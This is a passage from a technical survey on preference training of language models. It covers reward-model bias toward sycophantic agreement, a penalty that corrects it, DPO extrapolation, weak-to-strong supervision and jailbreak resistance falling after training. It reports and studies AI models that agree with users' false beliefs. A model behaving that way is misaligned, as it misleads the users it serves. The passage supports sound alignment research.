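To explain where the scores come from, Shapira and colleagues consider a reward model with unlimited data and capacity. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, can determine how the model scores agreement relative to correction. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the judge correctly, the mean reward gap between the agreeing and correcting answers equals the average, over mixed pairs, of the log-odds that the judge prefers the agreeing answer.

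A judge's slight preference for agreement is enough to cause a large shift in the model. A judge who picks the agreeing answer with probability 0.55 on every mixed pair has log-odds of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. This equals the gap in the first example, where a pressure of 20 raised agreement from 30 to 96 per cent. Because the judge favours agreement with whatever the user believes, having equal numbers of users on both sides of a question does not cancel the preference.

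Agreement can win most mixed pairs and still have a negative mean gap. Suppose that 90 per cent of agreeing answers beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the other 10 per cent are so bad that they win only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 per cent of mixed pairs, but the mean gap is about −0.09, because a near-certain loss counts for much more than a narrow win. But agreement would fall only at pressures below about 0.1. Beyond that, the very bad answers have largely disappeared and the moderately favoured ones dominate.

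A real judge's preferences may not fit any single set of scores. For example, the judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap is still positive if the judge's average log-odds exceed a bound that grows with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. If all the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent, a lean of 0.2 will not reverse if that error is below 1.8 percentage points.

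Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that averaging does not remove a persistent shift in one direction, even when the judges work independently. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for a shift toward agreement. Judges may favour an answer that feels supportive, or they may share the user's misconception and favour the answer that matches it. If shared misconceptions are important, people who label answers to their own prompts should produce more sycophantic reward models than independent judges do. This is a conjecture that Shapira and colleagues did not test. The shift toward agreement may also be modest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only a weak preference for validating answers in three human datasets, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

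### Measured gaps and the drift they predict

Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps in three public reward models trained on human comparisons: DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), an OpenLLaMA model (3 billion) and Beaver (7 billion). The prompts came from SycophancyEval, which adds a user's opinion to factual questions from sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Some users suggested a wrong answer, and others challenged a correct one with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then compared the two average scores.

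Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The share was slightly larger for the "Are you sure?" challenges and similar across the three reward models. Other reward models differ more. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using questions where they had scored the right answer highest. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored that answer highest in 22 to 55 per cent of cases.

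The measured gap may also partly reflect a preference for style. An answer written under instructions to support the user is likely to sound warmer and more confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. A few prompts also contain no false belief. In one, the user suggests "Blue" as the answer to a question about the model's favourite colour.

To test whether the gap predicts behaviour, the researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on a separate instruction-tuned Llama 3 model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher average score and fell on the others. The best-of-N theorem is exact, so it guarantees some relation between scores and selection, but two of the findings are informative beyond that. A gap measured on answers that one model wrote to order predicted the direction of change in another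 model's ordinary answers. The mean gap also gave the right sign, even though best-of-N depends on the top of the ranking. A version of the same Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original, but this comparison covered all the prompts and does not show how much of the rise came from those with a positive gap.

The effect in training can be small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with an automated judge whose instructions stressed values likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than in matching runs where the judge's instructions suppressed those values.

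### The smallest penalty that stops the growth

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. Among all students that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the student that ordinary training would produce. There is exactly one, and developers can in principle obtain it by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the score of every agreeing answer on a false-belief prompt:

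λ = max(0, log(M₁/M₀) / k)

With the steady lead of 0.2, λ is 0.2 at every pressure, which removes the lead. In the example with occasional high scores, λ is zero at a pressure of 1, 0.425 at 2 and 1.04 at 5. A penalty tuned at one pressure may therefore be too weak at a higher one.

The correction only keeps agreement at its starting level. It lowers the score of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so optimisation still favours the highest-scoring ones among them. In the second example, with the penalty in place at a pressure of 2, 30 per cent of answers still agree with the false belief, but 86 per cent of those are now the kind that scores 2, up from 10 per cent. If these answers score well because they are persuasive, users would see as much false agreement as before, and it would be more convincing.

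A separate λ for each prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single λ for all false-belief prompts, which limits agreement only on average. Both versions need a detector that recognises explicit and implied agreement, and a way to tell when the user is wrong. The model being trained may also learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. As evidence that the general approach works, they cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), in which Papadatos and Freedman detected signs of sycophancy inside a reward model and subtracted them from its score. This reduced sycophantic behaviour in several open models. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a larger sycophancy penalty also narrowed the gap between the ratings a piece of writing received when users said they liked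 it and when they said they disliked it. The formula minimises the total change to the student, but another trait could still grow, a side effect that Lamparth and colleagues study.

### Traits that spread from one prompt to another

The theorems treat each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding the model for agreeing with users when they are right may also make it agree more when they are wrong.

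Soubki and colleagues produced this effect with a reward that was always accurate. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time depending on the run. They then tested whether changing a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on models trained with no suggestions, or with suggestions that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing among four options.

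The covariance rule, applied to each prompt separately, predicts the opposite of what happened in the models that came to follow suggestions. On any question with a wrong suggestion, following it received no reward and the right answer received the full reward, so the ideal student would follow wrong suggestions less often than before. The small network apparently learned to follow suggestions on every question because doing so increased reward over the set as a whole.

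Soubki and colleagues could account for the change with a different covariance. They replaced the exponential of the reward with the factor by which each update changed an answer's probability. The change in a trait over one update is then the trait's covariance with that factor, a relation known in evolutionary biology as the Price equation. The sum of these covariances over training matched the measured change in suggestion-following to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the suggestion.

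Agreement was similar for 15 features of a larger model's internal activity while it trained on word problems. Features that initially went with reward generally grew, but they levelled off after three to five updates while the model's accuracy kept improving. An initial correlation can thus indicate the direction of a change without showing how long it will last.

The Price equation uses the network's probabilities after an update, so it includes any change that spreads from one prompt to another but cannot forecast the next update. The formula of Shapira and colleagues forecasts from the scores alone, but only for an ideal student that treats each prompt separately. Neither predicts how a network will generalise to kinds of answers so rare in the starting model that they never appear in a sample.

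## Experiments in which the student is better than the answers it compares

Geng and colleagues first tested extrapolation on a trait that a program can count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. When they asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, to include bold sections in its answers, it wrote 5.9 on average. To make training data, they asked the same model for answers with an exact number of sections and checked the count with a script. They then trained the model on these answers in several ways and counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

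| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitating answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, preferring one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Training on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two raised the average number of headings to 81.1, 27 times the number in the chosen answers. In one published example the count went from 5 to 89 because the model put nearly every word in bold, including "the" and "of". The controls, which used reversed and tied pairs, show that the direction came from the labels, not from the prompts or from DPO in general.

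The network learned that more headings are better, but the labels are also consistent with a rule that three is the ideal number, because three would still beat two. That rule would have brought the model down from 5.9 headings. The pairs contain no information about how many headings are too many.

It takes little to reach an average of 81.1 headings. Suppose each extra heading adds the same amount, w, to an answer's score, and the starting model's heading counts follow a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts) with a mean of 5.9. With β at 1, the ideal student's average is then 5.9 × exp(w), so an average of 81.1 needs a w of about 2.6. With that w, the Bradley–Terry formula gives three headings a 93 per cent chance of beating two, and labels that always favour three would justify an even larger w. A score that fits the training pairs without overstating the preference for headings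 can therefore lead to an absurd answer once the student can write more headings than the pairs contain.

The direction of the change is more informative than the exact figure of 81.1. Geng and colleagues tried four learning rates and two values of β and kept the run that did best on held-out prompts. If "best" meant the most headings, gentler training would have produced fewer. Imitation can also overshoot, since a model trained to copy answers with nine headings produced 24.6, possibly because bold text already in an answer makes more bold text likely.

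In this experiment, more headings counted as higher quality. Training greatly improved the model's answers by that measure, but a reader would find them close to unreadable. The update rule is the same whether the compared answers differ in headings, compliments or checked calculations.

### From headings to general quality

General quality is harder to count, so Geng and colleagues measured it by averaging scores on benchmarks for knowledge, mathematics, coding, truthfulness and instruction following. They ran two experiments in which the chosen answers came from models no better than the student.

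The first experiment used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored answers from many models. The researchers removed every answer from a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers. In the second experiment, the chosen answers were the student's own responses to 50,000 prompts, so they were exactly at its level. The rejected answers came from a smaller model in the same family.

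| Student and pairs | Before | After imitating the chosen answers | After DPO | After DPO with labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, filtered UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B, filtered UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B, own answers over those of Llama 3.2 3B | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 63.2 |

Imitation hurt in all three cases and the comparisons helped, but the gains were small. In the last row, the average rose by 0.4 points. About half of that came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell by 1.3 points. The drop after reversing the labels is better evidence than the gain, because it shows that the ranking of the answers mattered.

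Headings increased almost fourteenfold, while general quality rose by one or two per cent. A model can always add another heading, but it can become more accurate only where it already has the knowledge or skill to answer correctly. So if the two answers in a pair differ in both style and quality, the same amount of training could change the model's style much more than its quality.

### Matching a more expensive recipe

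The largest experiment replaced the preference data of Tülu 3, a family of open models. Tülu 3's developers had started with 271,000 prompts, collected answers from strong models with up to 72 billion parameters, and scored them with GPT-4o. The scoring alone cost roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took the chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge.

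The student's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. This 0.4-point difference is too small to favour either recipe, because the 63.4 comes from the best of several training runs. For another student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, the researchers had the same two Qwen models answer the prompts from that student's original preference data. The new pairs raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, while the original data raised it to 54.8.

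Not all of these results show a student surpassing its data. Qwen 2.5 3B and the student have similar averages (57.5 and 57.2) but very different strengths.

| Benchmark | Chosen model, Qwen 2.5 3B | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, scored by a language model) | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 57.2 | 46.8 | 57.7 |
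| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 31.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 15.7 | 29.6 | 31.7 |

Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen answers, scored twice as high as the student on MATH, so the student could improve there without extrapolating. About 85 per cent of the total published gain came on the seven benchmarks where Qwen started ahead. Still, the student finished well above Qwen on some of those seven, including GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2. On the benchmarks where the student clearly started ahead, it gained 7.3 points on IFEval but only one or two on reading comprehension and factual recall.

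A weaker pair gives cleaner evidence. Qwen 2.5 1.5B averages 45.8, more than 11 points below the student, but training the student to prefer its answers over the 0.5B model's raised the student's average from 57.2 to 59.3. The student also gave more correct answers on GSM8K, which is graded against an answer key. Its score rose from 76.0 to 79.8, although the chosen model scored 66.2. With the Llama pair, it rose from 76.0 to 81.5, although the chosen model scored 75.7.

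### How large the difference has to be

Geng and colleagues varied the size of the difference by using seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which can form 21 pairs. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each pair, always marking the larger model's answer as the preferred one.

Gains grew with the difference in rating between the chosen and rejected answers, up to about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fit the same curve. Improving the chosen answers helped until they were roughly as good as the student's own, but made little difference beyond that. Training the student to prefer the 3B model's answers to weaker ones helped more than training it to imitate the 72B model's answers, although the student had already imitated strong answers in an earlier stage of training.

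Pairing the 72B model with either the 32B or the 14B model made the student worse, and the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both answers are much better than the student's, training mostly suppresses good behaviour. This cannot be the whole explanation, because preferring the 32B model to the 14B model did not make the student worse, even though both are also much stronger than the student.

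The horizontal axis of this experiment is GPT-4o's rating of quality, which may favour longer answers. In a second test, the researchers used GPT-4o to relabel the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models, and its labels matched the size rule 80.5 per cent of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave a similar average score, 62.9 compared with 63.4 for the size labels. But on AlpacaEval 2, the student trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the student trained on size labels, and it scored lower on that test, which corrects for length. Both students had learned from the same answers, so the difference in length most likely came from the pairs where GPT-4o's labels differed from the size rule.

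### What the difference contains

Geng and colleagues read some of the pairs from their best dataset and found that the 3B model's answers were better in different ways. Some were correct where the 1.5B model's answers were wrong. Others had more detail, or showed step-by-step work where the smaller model gave only a final answer. Each of these differences could raise a benchmark score for a different reason. For example, a student that learns to work step by step may solve more problems without knowing more mathematics.

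The difference between the compared answers can also be harmful. The researchers tested their students with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. The scores below are averages over three tests, and higher scores mean greater resistance. The student started at 90.1.

| Preference data | Chosen model | Rejected model | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
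| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | many models | many models | 79.1 |

Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the smaller Qwen 2.5 model, so preferring its answers pushed the student towards being easier to jailbreak too. As a result, the pair with the best average on ordinary benchmarks did the most damage to safety. But the direction of the difference doesn't explain every result, since the Llama pair favoured the more resistant model and the student still lost eight points. Geng and colleagues suspect the prompts are the cause. They were the same for all four datasets and may bring out few useful differences in safety, and a student can lose a trait that training doesn't exercise.

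*Decomposing the Delta* tests whether correctness is the main thing a reasoning model learns from such pairs. The student was Nemotron-8B, which writes out long chains of reasoning. A smaller model, Nemotron-4B, attempted each of 3,500 mathematics problems several times, and the researchers formed four sets of pairs from its solutions. In the first set, the preferred solution was correct and the rejected one incorrect, and the second set reversed this. In the third, both solutions were correct, and in the fourth, both were incorrect.

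All four sets raised the student's average in mathematics, from about 71.1 per cent to between 71.9 and 73.0. Preferring a correct solution to an incorrect one helped most, and preferring one incorrect solution to another helped least. Even preferring an incorrect solution to a correct one raised the average. On science and other technical questions outside the training data, the student scored 57.3 and 57.1 per cent with the two sets in which the rejected solution was wrong, and 56.7 and 56.6 per cent with the two in which it was right. Learning to avoid a wrong solution may carry over to other subjects slightly better than learning to produce a right one.

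The paper concludes that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning and not in the final answer. This is plausible, since mostly sound reasoning can still end in a slip, but the experiment does not establish it. All the solutions came from the same model, and the paper reports no ratings to show that the chosen ones reasoned better. The researchers also picked the best checkpoint from each run, which could raise all four results a little. Training on pairs labeled by coin toss would show how much of the gain does not depend on the labels. The source was also not clearly weaker than the student, because Nemotron-4B scores higher than Nemotron-8B on GSM8K and lower on the hardest competition problems.

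The same paper has a better test of weak answers. The student solves 61 per cent of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition, while the s1 model with 7 billion parameters solves 18.5 per cent and the one with 3 billion solves 4.8 per cent. Training the student to imitate the 7B model's solutions made it worse, but training it to prefer those solutions to the 3B model's made it better.

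To find out what such pairs contain, the researchers had another language model, GPT-OSS-120b, rate the reasoning from 1 to 5 on five traits, including step coherence (whether each step follows from the previous one) and relevance (how much of the text was relevant). They kept s1-3B for the rejected answers and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. The chosen answers' lead grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points in step coherence and from 0.53 to 1.34 in relevance. As the chosen model improved, the student's mathematics scores hardly changed, but its science and coding scores rose. Because the leads on all five traits generally widened together, it is unclear from this result which trait was responsible for the gains.

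Training only on the pairs with the largest lead in one trait helps somewhat to narrow down which traits the model extrapolates. For pairs from s1-32B and s1-3B, the 5,000 with the largest leads worked about as well as all 16,500. Step coherence was generally the best trait to select by, but 87 per cent of its top 1,000 pairs were also in the top 1,000 for the coherence of the overall plan. The paper compares these subsets with the full dataset but not with random subsets of the same size, so some of the apparent benefit of selection may be only because 5,000 pairs are enough.

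### Similar gains, opposite habits

Training on two different pairs can raise the same score but produce different behaviour. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions using a search engine. Every source model scored lower than the student. The researchers then had a larger model annotate 500 of the trained model's search sessions for particular habits, and verified the annotations themselves.

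| Model | Average search score | Checks its information | Adapts its searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 50.7 | 57.2% | 23.6% |
| After Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | 52.9 | 75.9% | 14.7% |
| After Search-R1 7B over 3B | 53.7 | 5.3% | 88.9% |
| The two trained versions merged | 54.8 | 61.2% | 56.7% |

The score is F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer. The student trained on the Search-R1 pair almost stopped checking its information, yet it scored higher than the student trained on the other pair. Both improved by similar amounts, so a developer who looked only at the scores would miss the difference in their habits. That difference would matter more on questions where the first search result is misleading.

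The merged version combines two LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, each trained on a different pair. Merging the adapters from four pairs raised the score to 58.0. A single adapter trained on all four datasets scored 52.8, less than training on the Search-R1 pair alone. The researchers suggest that separate training preserves complementary behaviors.

These search results do not come from the contrast alone. Plain DPO had reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97 to 83 per cent, so the researchers switched to ORPO, which adds imitation of the chosen answer to the preference loss. They also removed badly formatted answers from the chosen side but not from the rejected side, so the labels also favoured good formatting. But imitation alone is unlikely to explain the gains, because the student scored lower than before training when it was trained only to imitate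 Qwen3 4B's answers.

The same study used ordinary DPO for mathematics and general knowledge. Training on answers from three different pairs of weaker models raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 72.5 to 73.3, 74.7 and 77.2. The best result came from preferring DeepSeek-R1 7B's answers to those of the 1.5B version, which suggests that the model family matters as well as the sizes.

Preferring the 7B ZeroSearch agent to the 3B one lowered Qwen3-8B's F1 score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several searches. ZeroSearch trains search agents on results generated by another language model and makes the task harder as training goes on. The researchers suspect that the two agents trained at different difficulty levels and so differed in much more than skill, but they did not test this. A pair trained with another self-play method, SSRL, also failed.

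### Small gains from a single pair of models

In October 2026, Curci and colleagues reported much weaker results from labelling answers by model size. They took the prompts from a preference dataset made for the 1B version of OLMo 2, an open model. Several models had written the original answers, and a language model had judged them. Curci and colleagues replaced these with new answers from one pair of models at a time and always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred.

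Training students to prefer Qwen3 4B's answers over Qwen3 0.6B's improved three of the six students and made three worse. Changes in their average scores across seven benchmarks ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.6. The original dataset improved all six, by 0.5 to 3.8 points. The researchers then tried four more model pairs on four of these students, and all five pairs on OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the prompts were meant for.

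| Preference data | Chosen answer is longer | Average change, four chat models | Change, OLMo2-1B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, many models and a judge | 55% | +2.5 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | +0.5 | −0.5 |

On average, the single pairs did far worse than the original data, although two of them did at least as well for one student, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Length does not explain the ranking, since the pairs that most often favoured the longer answer were not consistently the best or the worst.

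Several differences from the original experiments make this a poor test of whether a student can surpass its data. Most of the models that wrote the chosen answers were probably better than the students. For example, Gemma 2 27B and 9B average 79 and 73 per cent on three benchmarks where Mistral-7B-Instruct averages 44. In this pair, the rejected answers also came from a model far better than the student, much as in the two harmful Qwen pairs of Geng and colleagues. Yet the Gemma pair was the best of the five for Mistral, so the results do not follow a simple rule.

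The students were also different. Six of the seven had already been through chat training, whereas Tülu-3-8B-SFT and OLMo-2-7B-SFT had been trained only by imitation and probably had more room to improve. When Geng and colleagues started from finished chat models, they also found gains of only 0.4 to 1.2 points, so the two studies' results for this kind of student are closer than their conclusions suggest.

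Learning rate may account for some of the losses. In their first experiments, Curci and colleagues tried three learning rates for the new pairs, and the lowest often worked best. They later extended the range to lower rates after finding that higher ones could push a student below its starting level. The figures for Qwen3 4B over 0.6B, which include the worst losses, come from the earlier range. The theory of linear classifiers likewise predicts that a useful difference can do harm if training goes too far.

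The OLMo2-1B-SFT result is the hardest to reconcile with the earlier success. The model had learned only by imitation, and it gained almost five points from the original data but only 0.7 from the best pair. In two of the five datasets, the rejected answers came from OLMo 2 1B Instruct, a further-trained version of the same model. That version scores 67 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 52 per cent for the student, so those datasets trained the student away from answers better than its own. This may explain the two losses, but not why the Qwen pairs helped so little.

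Curci and colleagues attribute the weak results to stylistic habits that reveal which model wrote an answer. During training, the students learned to tell chosen from rejected answers about 27 per cent more accurately than they did on the original data, but they did not improve more on benchmarks. This alone does not prove that the students relied on style, because a larger gap in real quality would also make the answers easier to tell apart.

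A more direct test used 11 formatting features of answers to GSM8K problems, such as bold text, numbered lists and a box around the final result, but not length. A simple classifier that saw only these features ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one 83 per cent of the time for one pair of OLMo 2 models, and 100 per cent of the time for a second, deliberately extreme pair. The students could therefore have used formatting as a shortcut, but it is unproven whether they did and whether this caused the poor scores.

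If model-specific habits are the problem, mixing models should help. The researchers drew chosen and rejected answers from the same models as before, but in varying combinations. Three of the four students scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than with the average single pair, and the fourth did not benefit. A larger pool of nine models, which the researchers sorted into three levels by benchmark score, did better for three students, with total gains of 0.5 to 2.0 points. But the larger pool also changed the quality of the answers and the gaps between them, so the improvement does not come from variety alone. Most of the improvement was on IFEval, where Qwen1.5-4B-Chat, for instance, gained 9.1 points while losing 3.1 on GSM8K.

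The developers of Olmo 3 still used a single pair of models to train a full-scale model, preferring answers from Qwen3 32B to those from Qwen3 0.6B. Curci and colleagues report that the developers found such pairs and judged answers from many models to be complementary. When Curci and colleagues generated new answers with the two Qwen3 models, the larger model's answer was longer in 81 per cent of pairs, typically by about 520 characters. This length bias depends on the prompts and settings, so it may differ in Olmo 3's data, but a developer who uses this pair has reason to check for it.

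Both this study and that of Geng and colleagues changed the DPO loss to limit the effect of length. They divided each answer's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens, so that an answer no longer gets a larger implied score merely for being long. The student can still learn that the chosen answers are longer, if they are, and the change does nothing about headings or boxed results.

### Varying quality and style separately

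None of these four studies varies quality and a style trait independently in pairs where both answers are below the student's level. The heading experiment changes the style and lets quality vary by chance. The experiments with models of different sizes change quality along with every other difference between the models. Curci and colleagues note that manipulating the style features during training would show whether those features cause the harm, but they considered this impractical for a large and varied dataset, where the relevant features vary by kind of prompt.

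This would be easier to test on a narrow task such as GSM8K, where Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7, the 1B model scores 44.4, and the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, starts at 76.0. A researcher could prefer the 3B model's answer to the 1B model's in every pair and use a script to add headings without changing the words. The chosen answer would always have more headings in one dataset and fewer in another, and in a third the number of headings would be unrelated to the label. After each run, the researcher could compare the student's accuracy with its use of headings. If accuracy rose less with the first dataset than with the third, the easier trait, headings, would be taking up part of the signal that otherwise improves the student's mathematics. If accuracy rose equally with all three while the use of headings changed in different directions, a student could extrapolate a useless trait without losing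 gains in accuracy.

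## Experiments in which the student is better than the judge

In the experiments with weak answers, the labels usually came from a rule that picked the better answer more often than not. A judge less able than the student creates a different problem, because it may be wrong on the examples where the student most needs help. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI designed an experiment to measure how well a student performs when trained on a weaker judge's labels, and most later studies follow their design.

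These experiments start from a task with known correct labels and split the examples in half. A small pretrained model, the judge, learns the task from the correct labels on the first half, then labels the second half, making some mistakes. A much larger pretrained model, the student, learns from the judge's labels alone. Another copy of the large model learns from correct labels, and its score serves as the ceiling for the student's score.

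### The performance gap recovered

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from judge to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − judge) / (ceiling − judge)

A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its judge, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well with weak labels as it would have with correct ones. In one experiment, the judge was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the students were classifiers built on two newer models trained on unlabeled images.

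| Student | Judge's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The second student is more accurate but has the lower PGR, because its ceiling is much higher.

The ratio becomes meaningless when the judge is almost as good as the ceiling. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports one PGR of 1,537.5 per cent. The paper's other figures imply that the ceiling was only about 0.08 percentage points above the judge. The student had gained about 1.2 points, and dividing 1.2 by 0.08 gives 15. If the ceiling had been a tenth of a point lower, as it easily might with a different random seed, the PGR would have been about −60.

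PGR also doesn't account for how well the student performed before training. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), the judge answered 43.1 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, and the student started at 65.1 per cent. The student reached 69.3 per cent after training on the judge's labels and 73.8 per cent after training on correct ones. Its PGR was therefore 0.85, but it would have been 0.72 without any training. *Trust Functions* instead measures recovery from the student's starting level, which gives 0.48.

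### Language tasks, chess puzzles and preferences

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. They first trained the students on the judges' labels with no special precautions.

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | One of two labels, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct | Above 0.2 even for very weak judges, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
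| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0 for the smallest judges, sometimes above 0.4 when judge and student are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Which of two answers a person preferred | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Stays low |

The students nearly always beat their judges, but a student can do so and still end up worse than it started. Some chess students with very weak judges did worse than the same model with no training on puzzles.

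Reward modelling is the task closest to preference training, and it had the lowest PGR. Burns and colleagues leave open why, but two of their experiments give some evidence. When the judge was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data, which suggests that it was beginning to fit the judge's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked, which requires the correct labels, raised PGR by only about 0.05 in reward modelling, compared with 0.15 on the language datasets. Overfitting to the judge therefore explains only a small part of the shortfall.

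The other clue comes from training the student to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate answers, good and bad, before showing it any of the judge's labels. This extra stage raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, and stopping training at the best moment as well brought it to between 0.3 and 0.4. Perhaps pretraining had taught the student a good deal about school science but had not given it a ready representation of what people like in a chatbot's answer. But people or stronger models had written some of the candidate answers, so this stage may also have given the student information that the judge lacked.

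### Learning the task or learning the judge

Training on weak labels may draw out what the student already knows about the task, or it may teach the student to predict the judge's labels, including the mistakes. With unlimited data and enough capacity, predicting the judge's labels minimizes the training loss.

In experiments by Burns and colleagues, students generally agreed with their judges more often than the judges were right, so they must have copied some of the judges' errors. For example, if a judge is right 70 per cent of the time and a student agrees with it 80 per cent of the time, the two must share the same wrong answer on at least 10 per cent of examples. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

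A further test suggests that the weak labels draw out knowledge the model already has. A simple linear classifier, fitted with correct labels to a large model's internal activity, was 72 per cent accurate. The same kind of classifier was 78 per cent accurate when the model had first been trained on the weak labels, so training on partly wrong labels had made the correct answer easier to extract from the model's activity. The student's own output was less accurate than this second classifier, which means the student made some errors even though its representations contained the information needed to avoid them.

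*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that theories of why the student does better than copying the judge usually give it more capacity than the judge, regularise its training more heavily or stop its training early. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), Oh, Song and Yun analyse a small neural network that learns from a linear one. With abundant data, the student corrects the judge's labels early in training, but further training can make it worse again. Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in performance.

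Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show mathematically how labels can draw out what a two-layer reward model learned in pretraining. Each answer is a list of d numbers, and the true reward is a sum of parts that each depend on a single direction in the d-dimensional space. In pretraining, the student learned a smaller space of s dimensions that contains the direction for the judge's speciality, but not the direction itself.

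1. The student produces examples that lie almost entirely in the smaller space.
2. The judge, a small network that has already learned this one part of the reward, scores them.
3. The algorithm transforms each score so that the direction shows up more strongly, and uses it to update the student.
4. Many of the student's units turn toward the right direction after a number of steps that grows roughly as s^1.5, whatever the size of d.

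In a 1,024-dimensional simulation with a smaller space of 128 dimensions, units that started close enough to the direction reached a cosine of about 0.95 with it within 10,000 steps. Units that represented a second, related part of the reward stayed where they were. When Awano and Suzuki trained the student on correct scores for examples spread over all 1,024 dimensions, it had not finished learning after 20 million steps, and the units for the second part had drifted toward the first. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the choice of examples and the transformed scores, and replacing a good judge with a weak one would not produce it.

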